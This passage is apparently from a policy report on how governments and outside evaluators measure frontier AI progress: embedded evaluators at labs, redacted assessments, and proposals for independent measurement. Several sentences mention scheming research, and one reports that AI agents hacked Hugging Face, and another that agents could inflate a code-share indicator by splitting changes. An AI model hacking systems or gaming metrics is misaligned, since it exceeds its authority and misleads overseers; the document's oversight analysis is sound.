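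The framework for these reviews is also confidential. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), advocacy groups asked the president to publish it. Without the framework, outsiders can't tell what information the government receives from the companies.

### Evaluators inside the building

Anthropic and OpenAI have gone further than the accord requires by letting outsiders work inside their companies. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had begun to receive "employee-like access". According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams.

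In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other assessors: Apollo Research, which tests models for deception; Goodfire, which studies their internal workings; and Transluce, which builds tools for examining how they behave. OpenAI had already been giving outside evaluators early versions of its models since GPT-4. For example, Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists an assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol that compared it with versions saved before release. But such results usually appear when the company releases the model, too late to reveal an internal lead.

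| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Similar to internal risk teams; no customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Agreed separately with each assessor |
| Publication | No company veto over findings | Assessors publish independently; OpenAI can request delays |
| Redaction | Narrowly defined; METR can dispute it publicly | OpenAI can remove confidential information |
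| Legal duty to continue access | None under current US law | None under current US law |

Anthropic offers more generous terms on paper, but only to METR. It has three tiers of access. Evaluators in the first tier do narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the second get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. METR is in the third. SecureBio, which is reviewing Anthropic's assessment of chemical and biological risks, is in the first.

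The arrangement in the last row of the table gives companies influence even if they never use it. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access has a downside. Anthropic accepts that evaluators shouldn't own its shares or depend on it financially or operationally. Donations fund METR, which takes no payment for its assessments, though companies give it free use of their models. But however it is funded, an evaluator that specialises in frontier models needs companies to give it access.

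METR's staff could pass the one-month test, since anyone with access to Anthropic's internal systems can see how a new model scores soon after its training ends. But an official can't just ask them. METR (2026) publishes part of its confidentiality policy, which gives each unreleased model an animal codename and limits discussion to the researchers working on it. Except in official communication, staff should also avoid saying that no lab has anything close to being able to do a certain task, which is what an official tracking a capability target would want to know.

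METR says it also gives technical help to the EU's AI Office and works with the British AI Security Institute. It can therefore advise a regulator while knowing about an internal model that the regulator has never heard of.

### A hundred pages, mostly redacted

METR's assessment of Anthropic's acceleration shows how much a company can remove before publication. The assessment began before the embedded arrangement and was separate from it, but its redaction terms were similar. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had used its redaction rights, and include a table of the evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

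Readers therefore know that progress roughly doubled but can't check most of the reasoning. METR wrote that the public had to rely on its judgment "more than we consider ideal", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The assessment also took longer than the one-month standard. Even if Model 2 finished training on July 31, METR's report came out 97 days later.

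Anthropic's own risk report was faster, coming out in August and covering the models the company had on 15 July. But the public version was more reassuring than the private one. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic put the speed-up from AI at "not yet" a factor of 2 in the public version, but in the private version it gave a central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

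The public wording was defensible, since 1.97 is less than 2, but misleading, because a reader could take "not yet by a factor of 2" to mean 1.3. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An official with only the public report would have had little reason to suspect this.

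Outside review had changed one of Anthropic's reports before. In May, METR (2026) published its finding that the February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version. An evaluator with access to both the public and nonpublic versions can therefore correct a misleading public statement, but the correction may take months.

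### The companies' case for secrecy

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them, saying that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would reveal commercially sensitive information and could show other developers how to go faster. If rapid progress is dangerous, helping rivals speed up increases the danger. Anthropic also argues that some safety information would be useful to malicious actors.

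This is a good argument for hiding methods but a much weaker one for hiding a single score, because knowing that a model gets 80% on a test doesn't show anyone how to build it. Competitors might still cut safety work if they learn from a score that they are further behind than they thought. But a company could report the score to the government in confidence, and tax offices already keep businesses' accounts confidential.

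The companies also worry that evaluators will carry secrets from one company to another. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that measures under discussion included having company employees watch evaluators and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. The concern is reasonable, since a few remarks about a training method could be very valuable to a rival.

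But barring people from working at two companies would make it harder to find out which one is ahead. The comparison is feasible when companies cooperate. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models during the same month for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR was looking for signs that AI agents might act against their developers' wishes, but a similar exercise could have scored all the models on the same tests.

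### The evaluators' case for access

More than 200 researchers, including the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed a letter setting minimum conditions for outside evaluation. They want evaluators to control their findings, have broad access and be protected from retaliation. METR separately proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, publish assessments promptly and disclose limits on access.

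An investigation at OpenAI shows why access matters. After agents using its models hacked the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, examine what had happened. The two groups had planned to spend two days there but needed six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after noticing gaps in the data. If they had left on schedule, they would have based their conclusions on incomplete records, though OpenAI may not have intended that.

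METR and Redwood praised the access they eventually got and stood by their findings. But they acknowledged that, when drafting and redacting the report, they had considered the risk of deterring companies from inviting evaluators in after a serious incident. This compromise is understandable, since companies might not have let them in again after a harsher report. It also means that a company can influence what an evaluator publishes even if it redacts nothing.

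## Proposals for independent measurement

Researchers, auditors and international bodies have suggested six main ways to make measurement less dependent on companies' permission and ministries' own figures:

| Design | What it would measure | Who would run it | Source of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government monitoring unit | AI's capabilities, spread and effects | Government, with contractors | Research papers, products on sale, company reports |
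| Competitiveness framework | A country's position relative to others | Policy analysts | Existing statistics and databases |
| Shared scales and methods | What AI can do | International bodies | Benchmarks, joint tests and expert judgment |
| Evaluation in real settings | Whether AI improves a service | Agencies and outside researchers | Trials and office records |
| Provider usage data | Who uses AI, and for what | AI companies or a statistical office | Accounts and requests |
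| Rules for evaluators' independence | Whether other measurements are accurate | A body that assigns and pays evaluators | Repeat measurements |

### A government monitoring unit

*Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021) proposed that governments measure AI continuously, as they do inflation and road traffic. Permanent teams would test products already on sale, follow research through papers and benchmarks, and track AI adoption in each sector. Governments would set the objectives and keep the main datasets, but could pay universities or companies to do some of the work.

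Face recognition already offered a partial precedent. In 2018 the academic project Gender Shades found that several companies' systems performed unevenly across genders and skin types, and IBM updated its system in response. NIST tested more than a hundred systems the following year. Whittlestone and Clark wanted such tests to run continuously, because companies keep changing their products.

Whittlestone and Clark did not want governments to have privileged access to companies' internal information. A monitoring team would mostly see what an ordinary customer sees, which makes the design cheap and fairly uncontroversial. But such a team would have missed Anthropic's unreleased models in 2026. Whittlestone and Clark also worried that a government might create a measurement body whose results no policymaker uses, so they suggested starting with small pilots that each answer a specific policy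 question.

The American and British institutes now do part of this work, mainly for security risks. NIST set up a consortium in 2024 that grew to about 280 members, but has not published records of the group's meetings, goals or accomplishments, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. NIST relaunched the consortium in 2026 with six task groups, including one on testing and evaluation.

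Whittlestone and Clark predicted that if governments did not act, private companies would fund measurement that served commercial interests. This has partly come true. South Korea's ministry relied on a private company for its main test, and some of the most detailed data on AI use come from Microsoft and from Anthropic, Clark's employer when the paper came out. Non-profits such as METR have also filled some of the gap.

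Measurement by non-profits can also depend on self-reporting. In July 2026 Partnership on AI, a non-profit with more than 150 partner organisations, announced a public "Progress Hub" in which organisations will document their own work on responsible AI. Some partners are helping to fund the hub. The group promises an independent yearly assessment of the data but doesn't explain in its announcement how anyone will verify the entries.

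Newer proposals would have companies disclose more. *The Closing Window* (2026) calls for mandatory reports on capabilities, incidents and hardware stocks, with protection for whistleblowers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) suggests standard indicators of how much AI contributes to AI research, such as the share of code changes that agents write. These disclosures could reveal that a company's internal models are ahead of its public ones much earlier than tests of the public models could, but the companies would supply the figures.

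Some of the indicators would also be easy to inflate. If people and agents each make 100 code changes, the agents' share is 50%. If the agents split each of their changes into three, their share rises to 75% with no extra work done.

*Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) instead proposes a monitoring function inside ministries, courts and regulators. Each would track how long AI can work on its own and how reliably it works in the institution's field. This should produce figures that officials need, but a ministry with a deployment quota would be judging whether its own AI was good enough.

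### How GAO's framework could rank three countries

At the request of four senators, GAO published a framework in May 2026 for comparing countries' competitiveness in AI. It has four steps:

1. Choose the outcome that policymakers care about.
2. Choose indicators, separating "drivers" that help cause the outcome from "signals" of progress toward it.
3. Collect and analyse the data.
4. Develop policy options and report the results.

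GAO illustrates the steps with a hypothetical case and doesn't rank any real countries. In this case, policymakers want to help their companies export AI, so analysts compare countries' influence over global technical standards. Possible drivers include research spending and participation in standards organisations, and one of the signals is the number of notable AI models.

Even simple indicators need care. GAO's analysts look at each country's level of participation in the International Organization for Standardization, because only full members can vote on its standards and a simple count of members would be misleading. They also can't find figures for AI research spending alone, so they use spending on all research.

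Suppose the analysts score three invented countries from 0 to 100 on each indicator, then combine the scores in three ways:

| | Country A | Country B | Country C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participation in standards bodies | 30 | 70 | 95 |
| Research spending | 80 | 70 | 60 |
| Notable AI models | 100 | 64 | 40 |
| **Average with equal weights** | **70.0** | 68.0 | 65.0 |
| **Average with half the weight on participation** | 60.0 | 68.5 | **72.5** |
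| **Geometric mean** | 62.1 | **67.9** | 61.1 |

Each country ranks first once. The geometric mean is the cube root of the three scores multiplied together, so one very low score lowers the result more than it would in an ordinary average. The geometric mean makes sense if a country needs all three strengths to influence standards, while an ordinary average makes sense if excellent models can compensate for rarely attending meetings.

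The choice of indicator matters as much as the weights. A country that spends 4% of a $1 trillion economy on research ranks higher by share of GDP than one that spends 2% of a $20 trillion economy, but lower by total spending ($40 billion against $400 billion). Analysts can also count the same strength twice, for example by including both research spending and the number of research papers.

GAO recommends repeating the analysis with different choices to see whether the ranking holds. In this example it doesn't, so the analysts should report that no country clearly leads. They could still advise country A to send more engineers to standards meetings, because its participation score is low whatever the weights.

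The framework leaves analysts a lot of discretion. The hypothetical analysts in GAO's example try several weightings and then adopt the one that "allows for meaningful insights", and an official who wanted country A to win could choose weights the same way. Publishing the weights before collecting the data would prevent this, but it wouldn't remove bias in the data. Some experts told GAO that AI data sources, possibly including professional networking sites, overrepresent the United States.

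### A common scale and a common method

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, measures AI against human abilities instead of ranking countries. Its indicators cover nine abilities, from language to robotic intelligence, each with five levels that lead up to full human equivalence. Experts rate AI by the level of tasks it can do accurately and consistently. The OECD says 32 experts wrote the technical chapters and another 25 reviewed them.

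A target of "level 4 in problem solving" on the OECD scale would stay fixed, unlike South Korea's 95%. But the scale's five levels are too few to show small differences. A model with 47 points on the Artificial Analysis index and one with 63 could easily be at the same OECD level.

Expert ratings also become outdated. OECD's *From PISA to AI* put large language models at level 3 for language, the highest rating of any kind of AI on that scale. That rating dates from mid-2025, several generations of models ago. The experts could update it with fairly little work, since the level descriptions can stay the same.

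In 2026 the OECD also compared its ratings of AI with the demands of different jobs, using what Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities* calls an AI Capability Gap Index. A government could use the index to decide which occupations a deployment mandate should cover, but not to measure adoption. The OECD (2026) notes that the effects on work will depend on adoption, regulation and how organisations change.

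The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science works on methods for measuring and evaluating AI. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. According to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, it began in November 2024 as a network of AI safety institutes and took its new name a year later, with the UK as coordinator.

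The network's first guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (NAAIMES, 2026), tells evaluators to define what they are measuring before they start, score every model's answers in the same way, and check automatic scoring against human judgments on a sample. It allows prompts to differ between models when the aim is to find each model's best performance. A government using the guide for a capability target would therefore need to decide whether the target refers to best performance or to performance under identical conditions.

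The guide doesn't cover how to interpret results, so two institutes could follow it, get the same score and still disagree about whether a country had met its target. It also leaves out tests of agents, a large part of the index South Korea used. Members plan to work on agents next, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). According to UK AISI, it was still an open question in February how to test a whole AI system, including the software around the model. South Korea will need an answer if it wants to measure "AI for Everyone".

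The members have some experience testing models together. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, describes an exercise led by Singapore, Japan and the UK on whether models follow safety rules in different languages. The same three countries led another on agents. South Korea could build on this by asking another member's institute, such as Singapore's, to run the next Korean evaluation. Singapore has little stake in which Korean company wins, though one government may be reluctant to embarrass another.

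The network isn't a neutral judge of the competition between the United States and China. China is not a member, and the American centre said in February that it would continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" there, according to NIST. *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (Finlay, 2026) suggests linking the institutes with the UN's new scientific panel on AI, which all 193 member states set up. That would involve many more countries, but a panel that answers to all of them might find it hard to publish an unflattering comparison.

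### Testing AI where people use it

A benchmark can show that a model diagnoses illness accurately, but not that a hospital makes fewer mistakes after buying it. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) argues that governments should test AI where people use it and keep testing after launch. To find out what the AI changed, researchers need a comparison group that works without it.

A randomised trial in Colorado tested a generative AI tool that helped staff establish the facts of benefit claims. Reviewers liked the tool, and results improved on past performance, but researchers found no time savings compared with the control group. A ministry that looked only at before-and-after figures and staff satisfaction would probably have reported a success. The tool may have made decisions more consistent between reviewers, which could be worth paying for but wasn't the benefit the researchers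 had expected.

Ho and colleagues argue that American agencies already have the legal authority for such tests. A 1993 law requires them to set goals and report results, and a 2018 law requires them to plan how they will study their programmes. Procurement rules let agencies demand prototypes and test what they buy. Ho and colleagues propose yearly performance figures for every AI system, ongoing quality checks for systems that need closer monitoring, and trials for those with the highest stakes.

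Agencies' records under these laws give reason for caution, though. The Social Security Administration aimed to process disability claims in 164 days in 2023 and took 218. It then set its 2025 goal at 215. The Department of Homeland Security reported that a system for screening travellers and cargo had beaten all its targets, but none measured accuracy or false alarms. In 2024, the department also listed 26 AI uses affecting people's rights, yet its 2025 evaluation plan didn't mention AI.

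Staffing is part of the problem. The Treasury employs more than 100,000 people but has fewer than five full-time staff dedicated to evaluation. Suppliers can also restrict testing. One AI company's contract with a leading law school prohibited any "test or review" of the product until the school negotiated the clause away. Ho and colleagues suggest making such clauses unenforceable in government contracts for high-stakes AI. This would cost little and help auditors as well as researchers.

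### What providers' records show

A trial can show whether AI helps one office, but not how many offices use it. AI companies can count users without surveying them. Anthropic's Economic Index uses software to sort samples of conversations with its Claude models by task. Microsoft estimates the share of each country's population that uses AI, starting with activity on its own products and adjusting for differences in internet access and market share.

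Usage data can show changes that people would struggle to report in a survey. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that the share of conversations in which people delegated a whole task to Claude had risen from 27% to 39% in about eight months. Usage data also include employees who use AI without telling their employer, and a company can publish the data much faster than the results of a yearly survey.

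The main weakness is that each company sees only its own customers. Suppose two countries have 10 million people each. In the first, 4 million use AI and a quarter of them use a particular provider. In the second, 5 million use AI but only a tenth of them use that provider. The provider sees 1 million users in the first country and 500,000 in the second, so the country with lower adoption appears to have twice the adoption of the other. Microsoft's adjustment for market share should reduce this error.

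A statistical office could do better by collecting the same figures from all large providers. Adding them up would count some people more than once. If three providers report 3 million, 2 million and 1 million users in a country of 10 million, the adoption rate could be anywhere from 30% to 60%. A short survey would narrow this range. If it shows that the average user has accounts with 1.5 of the providers, there are 4 million users and the rate is 40%.

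Many statistical offices can already compel businesses to answer surveys and must keep each firm's answers confidential. In 2024 the EU revised its law on official statistics so that statistical offices can request data from private companies in some circumstances. Using such powers to measure AI is still mostly a proposal, but the offices have long experience with other sensitive business figures.

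Secrecy is harder to guarantee in a market with few companies. If only two providers report, each can subtract its own figure from the published total to learn the other's. Statistical offices often withhold totals for this reason. They could instead publish the share of adults who use AI, rounded to the nearest five percentage points. Pooled data would still miss people who run open-weight models on their own computers.

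### Finding AI in official documents

Researchers can sometimes detect AI use without relying on anyone's records. In *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive*, Atkinson and O'Bryan (2026) ran 3,068 public documents from ten American and Chinese government-related sources through Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text. Pangram flagged almost no text in documents from 2021, but in documents from 2026 it flagged an average of 7% of the text from the Chinese sources and 5% from the American ones. The increase was statistically significant in four of the ten sources.

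The method could reveal AI use that official inventories leave out. The Pentagon doesn't have to publish an inventory, but the US Army's journal *Military Review* had one of the clearest signals, at 10%. The percentages aren't adoption rates, since a few heavy users could have produced most of the flagged text. The gap between the two countries is well within the margin of error.

Some samples were tiny, with only five documents from the White House science office in 2026. The detector may also work less well in Chinese, and its maker helped fund the study. Atkinson and O'Bryan recommend using the results to decide where to investigate further, not to accuse the author of a particular document.

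### Who chooses and pays the evaluator

Good data are of limited use if evaluators have reason to misreport them. Three of the proposed safeguards come from the Gujarat pollution trial: third-party assignment, payment from a common fund and back-checks. The trial supports using them together, but applying them to AI still rests on analogy. Few teams can test a frontier model, so random assignment would have fewer evaluators to choose from.

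A levy on AI developers could finance a common fund. If developers with combined annual revenue of $200 billion paid 0.02% of it, the fund would receive $40 million a year, four times the reported allocation of the American testing centre.

Ho and colleagues would start with charitable funding. They propose an "AI Evaluation Fund" and an organisation modelled on MDRC, a non-profit that the Ford Foundation and federal agencies helped create in the 1970s to test social programmes. MDRC shows that such an organisation can last. But a foundation may have its own views on AI, so several funders would be safer than one.

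Back-checks can also correct a reported total. Suppose a province reports that 5,000 factories use AI, and inspectors visit a random 100 of them and find that 30 don't. The true number is probably about 3,500, give or take 450. Inspectors should also visit some factories reported as not using AI, since otherwise they would miss any that do.

The fourth safeguard is to publish the methods. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* calls for enough detail that readers can understand a result and trust it. Evaluators would withhold dangerous material and secret test questions. The case for publishing rests mainly on reasoning rather than evidence, though the reasoning is persuasive. South Korea's Motif could calculate how much the ministry's scoring rule had disadvantaged it only because the ministry eventually released the scores.

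The choice of institution matters too:

| Who measures | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry | Has the records and can report quickly | Often gains from a high figure |
| Statistical office | Can survey a representative sample and protect answers | Is slow and rarely tests AI models |
| Audit office | Can compare reports with contracts and interview officials | Often arrives late and has less power over companies |
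| Private evaluator | Has the skills to test models | Depends on clients, donors or companies' permission |

A government can combine the strengths of an audit office and a private evaluator. For example, the audit office could hire the evaluator, so that the ministry that set the target doesn't also choose who judges progress toward it.

### Cost, secrecy, capture and ageing tests

Measuring a programme is cheap compared with running it. One per cent of the $3.5 billion that South Korea requested for its new frontier programme would be $35 million. Trials take time, and critics may say that they slow innovation. Ho and colleagues reply that testing makes suppliers compete on results instead of marketing, which could help good products spread faster. According to AISI, France's AI evaluation institute advises evaluators with small budgets to ask first what decision a result would change,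 then start with quick tests and go deeper only if those turn up something.

Trade secrets are an obstacle to testing unreleased models, but most of the designs don't require companies to reveal any. Monitoring teams can test products already on sale, and a statistical office needs to know only how many people use a model.

The ministry that set a target may still try to control the measurement. Giving the job to a statistical or audit office helps, but a government can cut that office's budget or close it. The Office of Evaluation Sciences, a small US government unit, completed more than 120 evaluations for different agencies from 2015. Ho and colleagues report that it no longer exists under the second Trump administration. They also point out that the strongest American rules on testing government AI rest on executive orders and budget-office guidance, which each new president can change.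 A law with its own funding would be harder to undo.

Tests can become too easy within months, but evaluators can replace the questions gradually. Suppose a test has 500 secret questions and evaluators replace the oldest 100 every six months. Each version shares 400 questions with the one before, which lets evaluators put old and new scores on one scale. After two and a half years, all the original questions have been replaced. This works as long as the shared questions stay secret and the best models still get some of them wrong.
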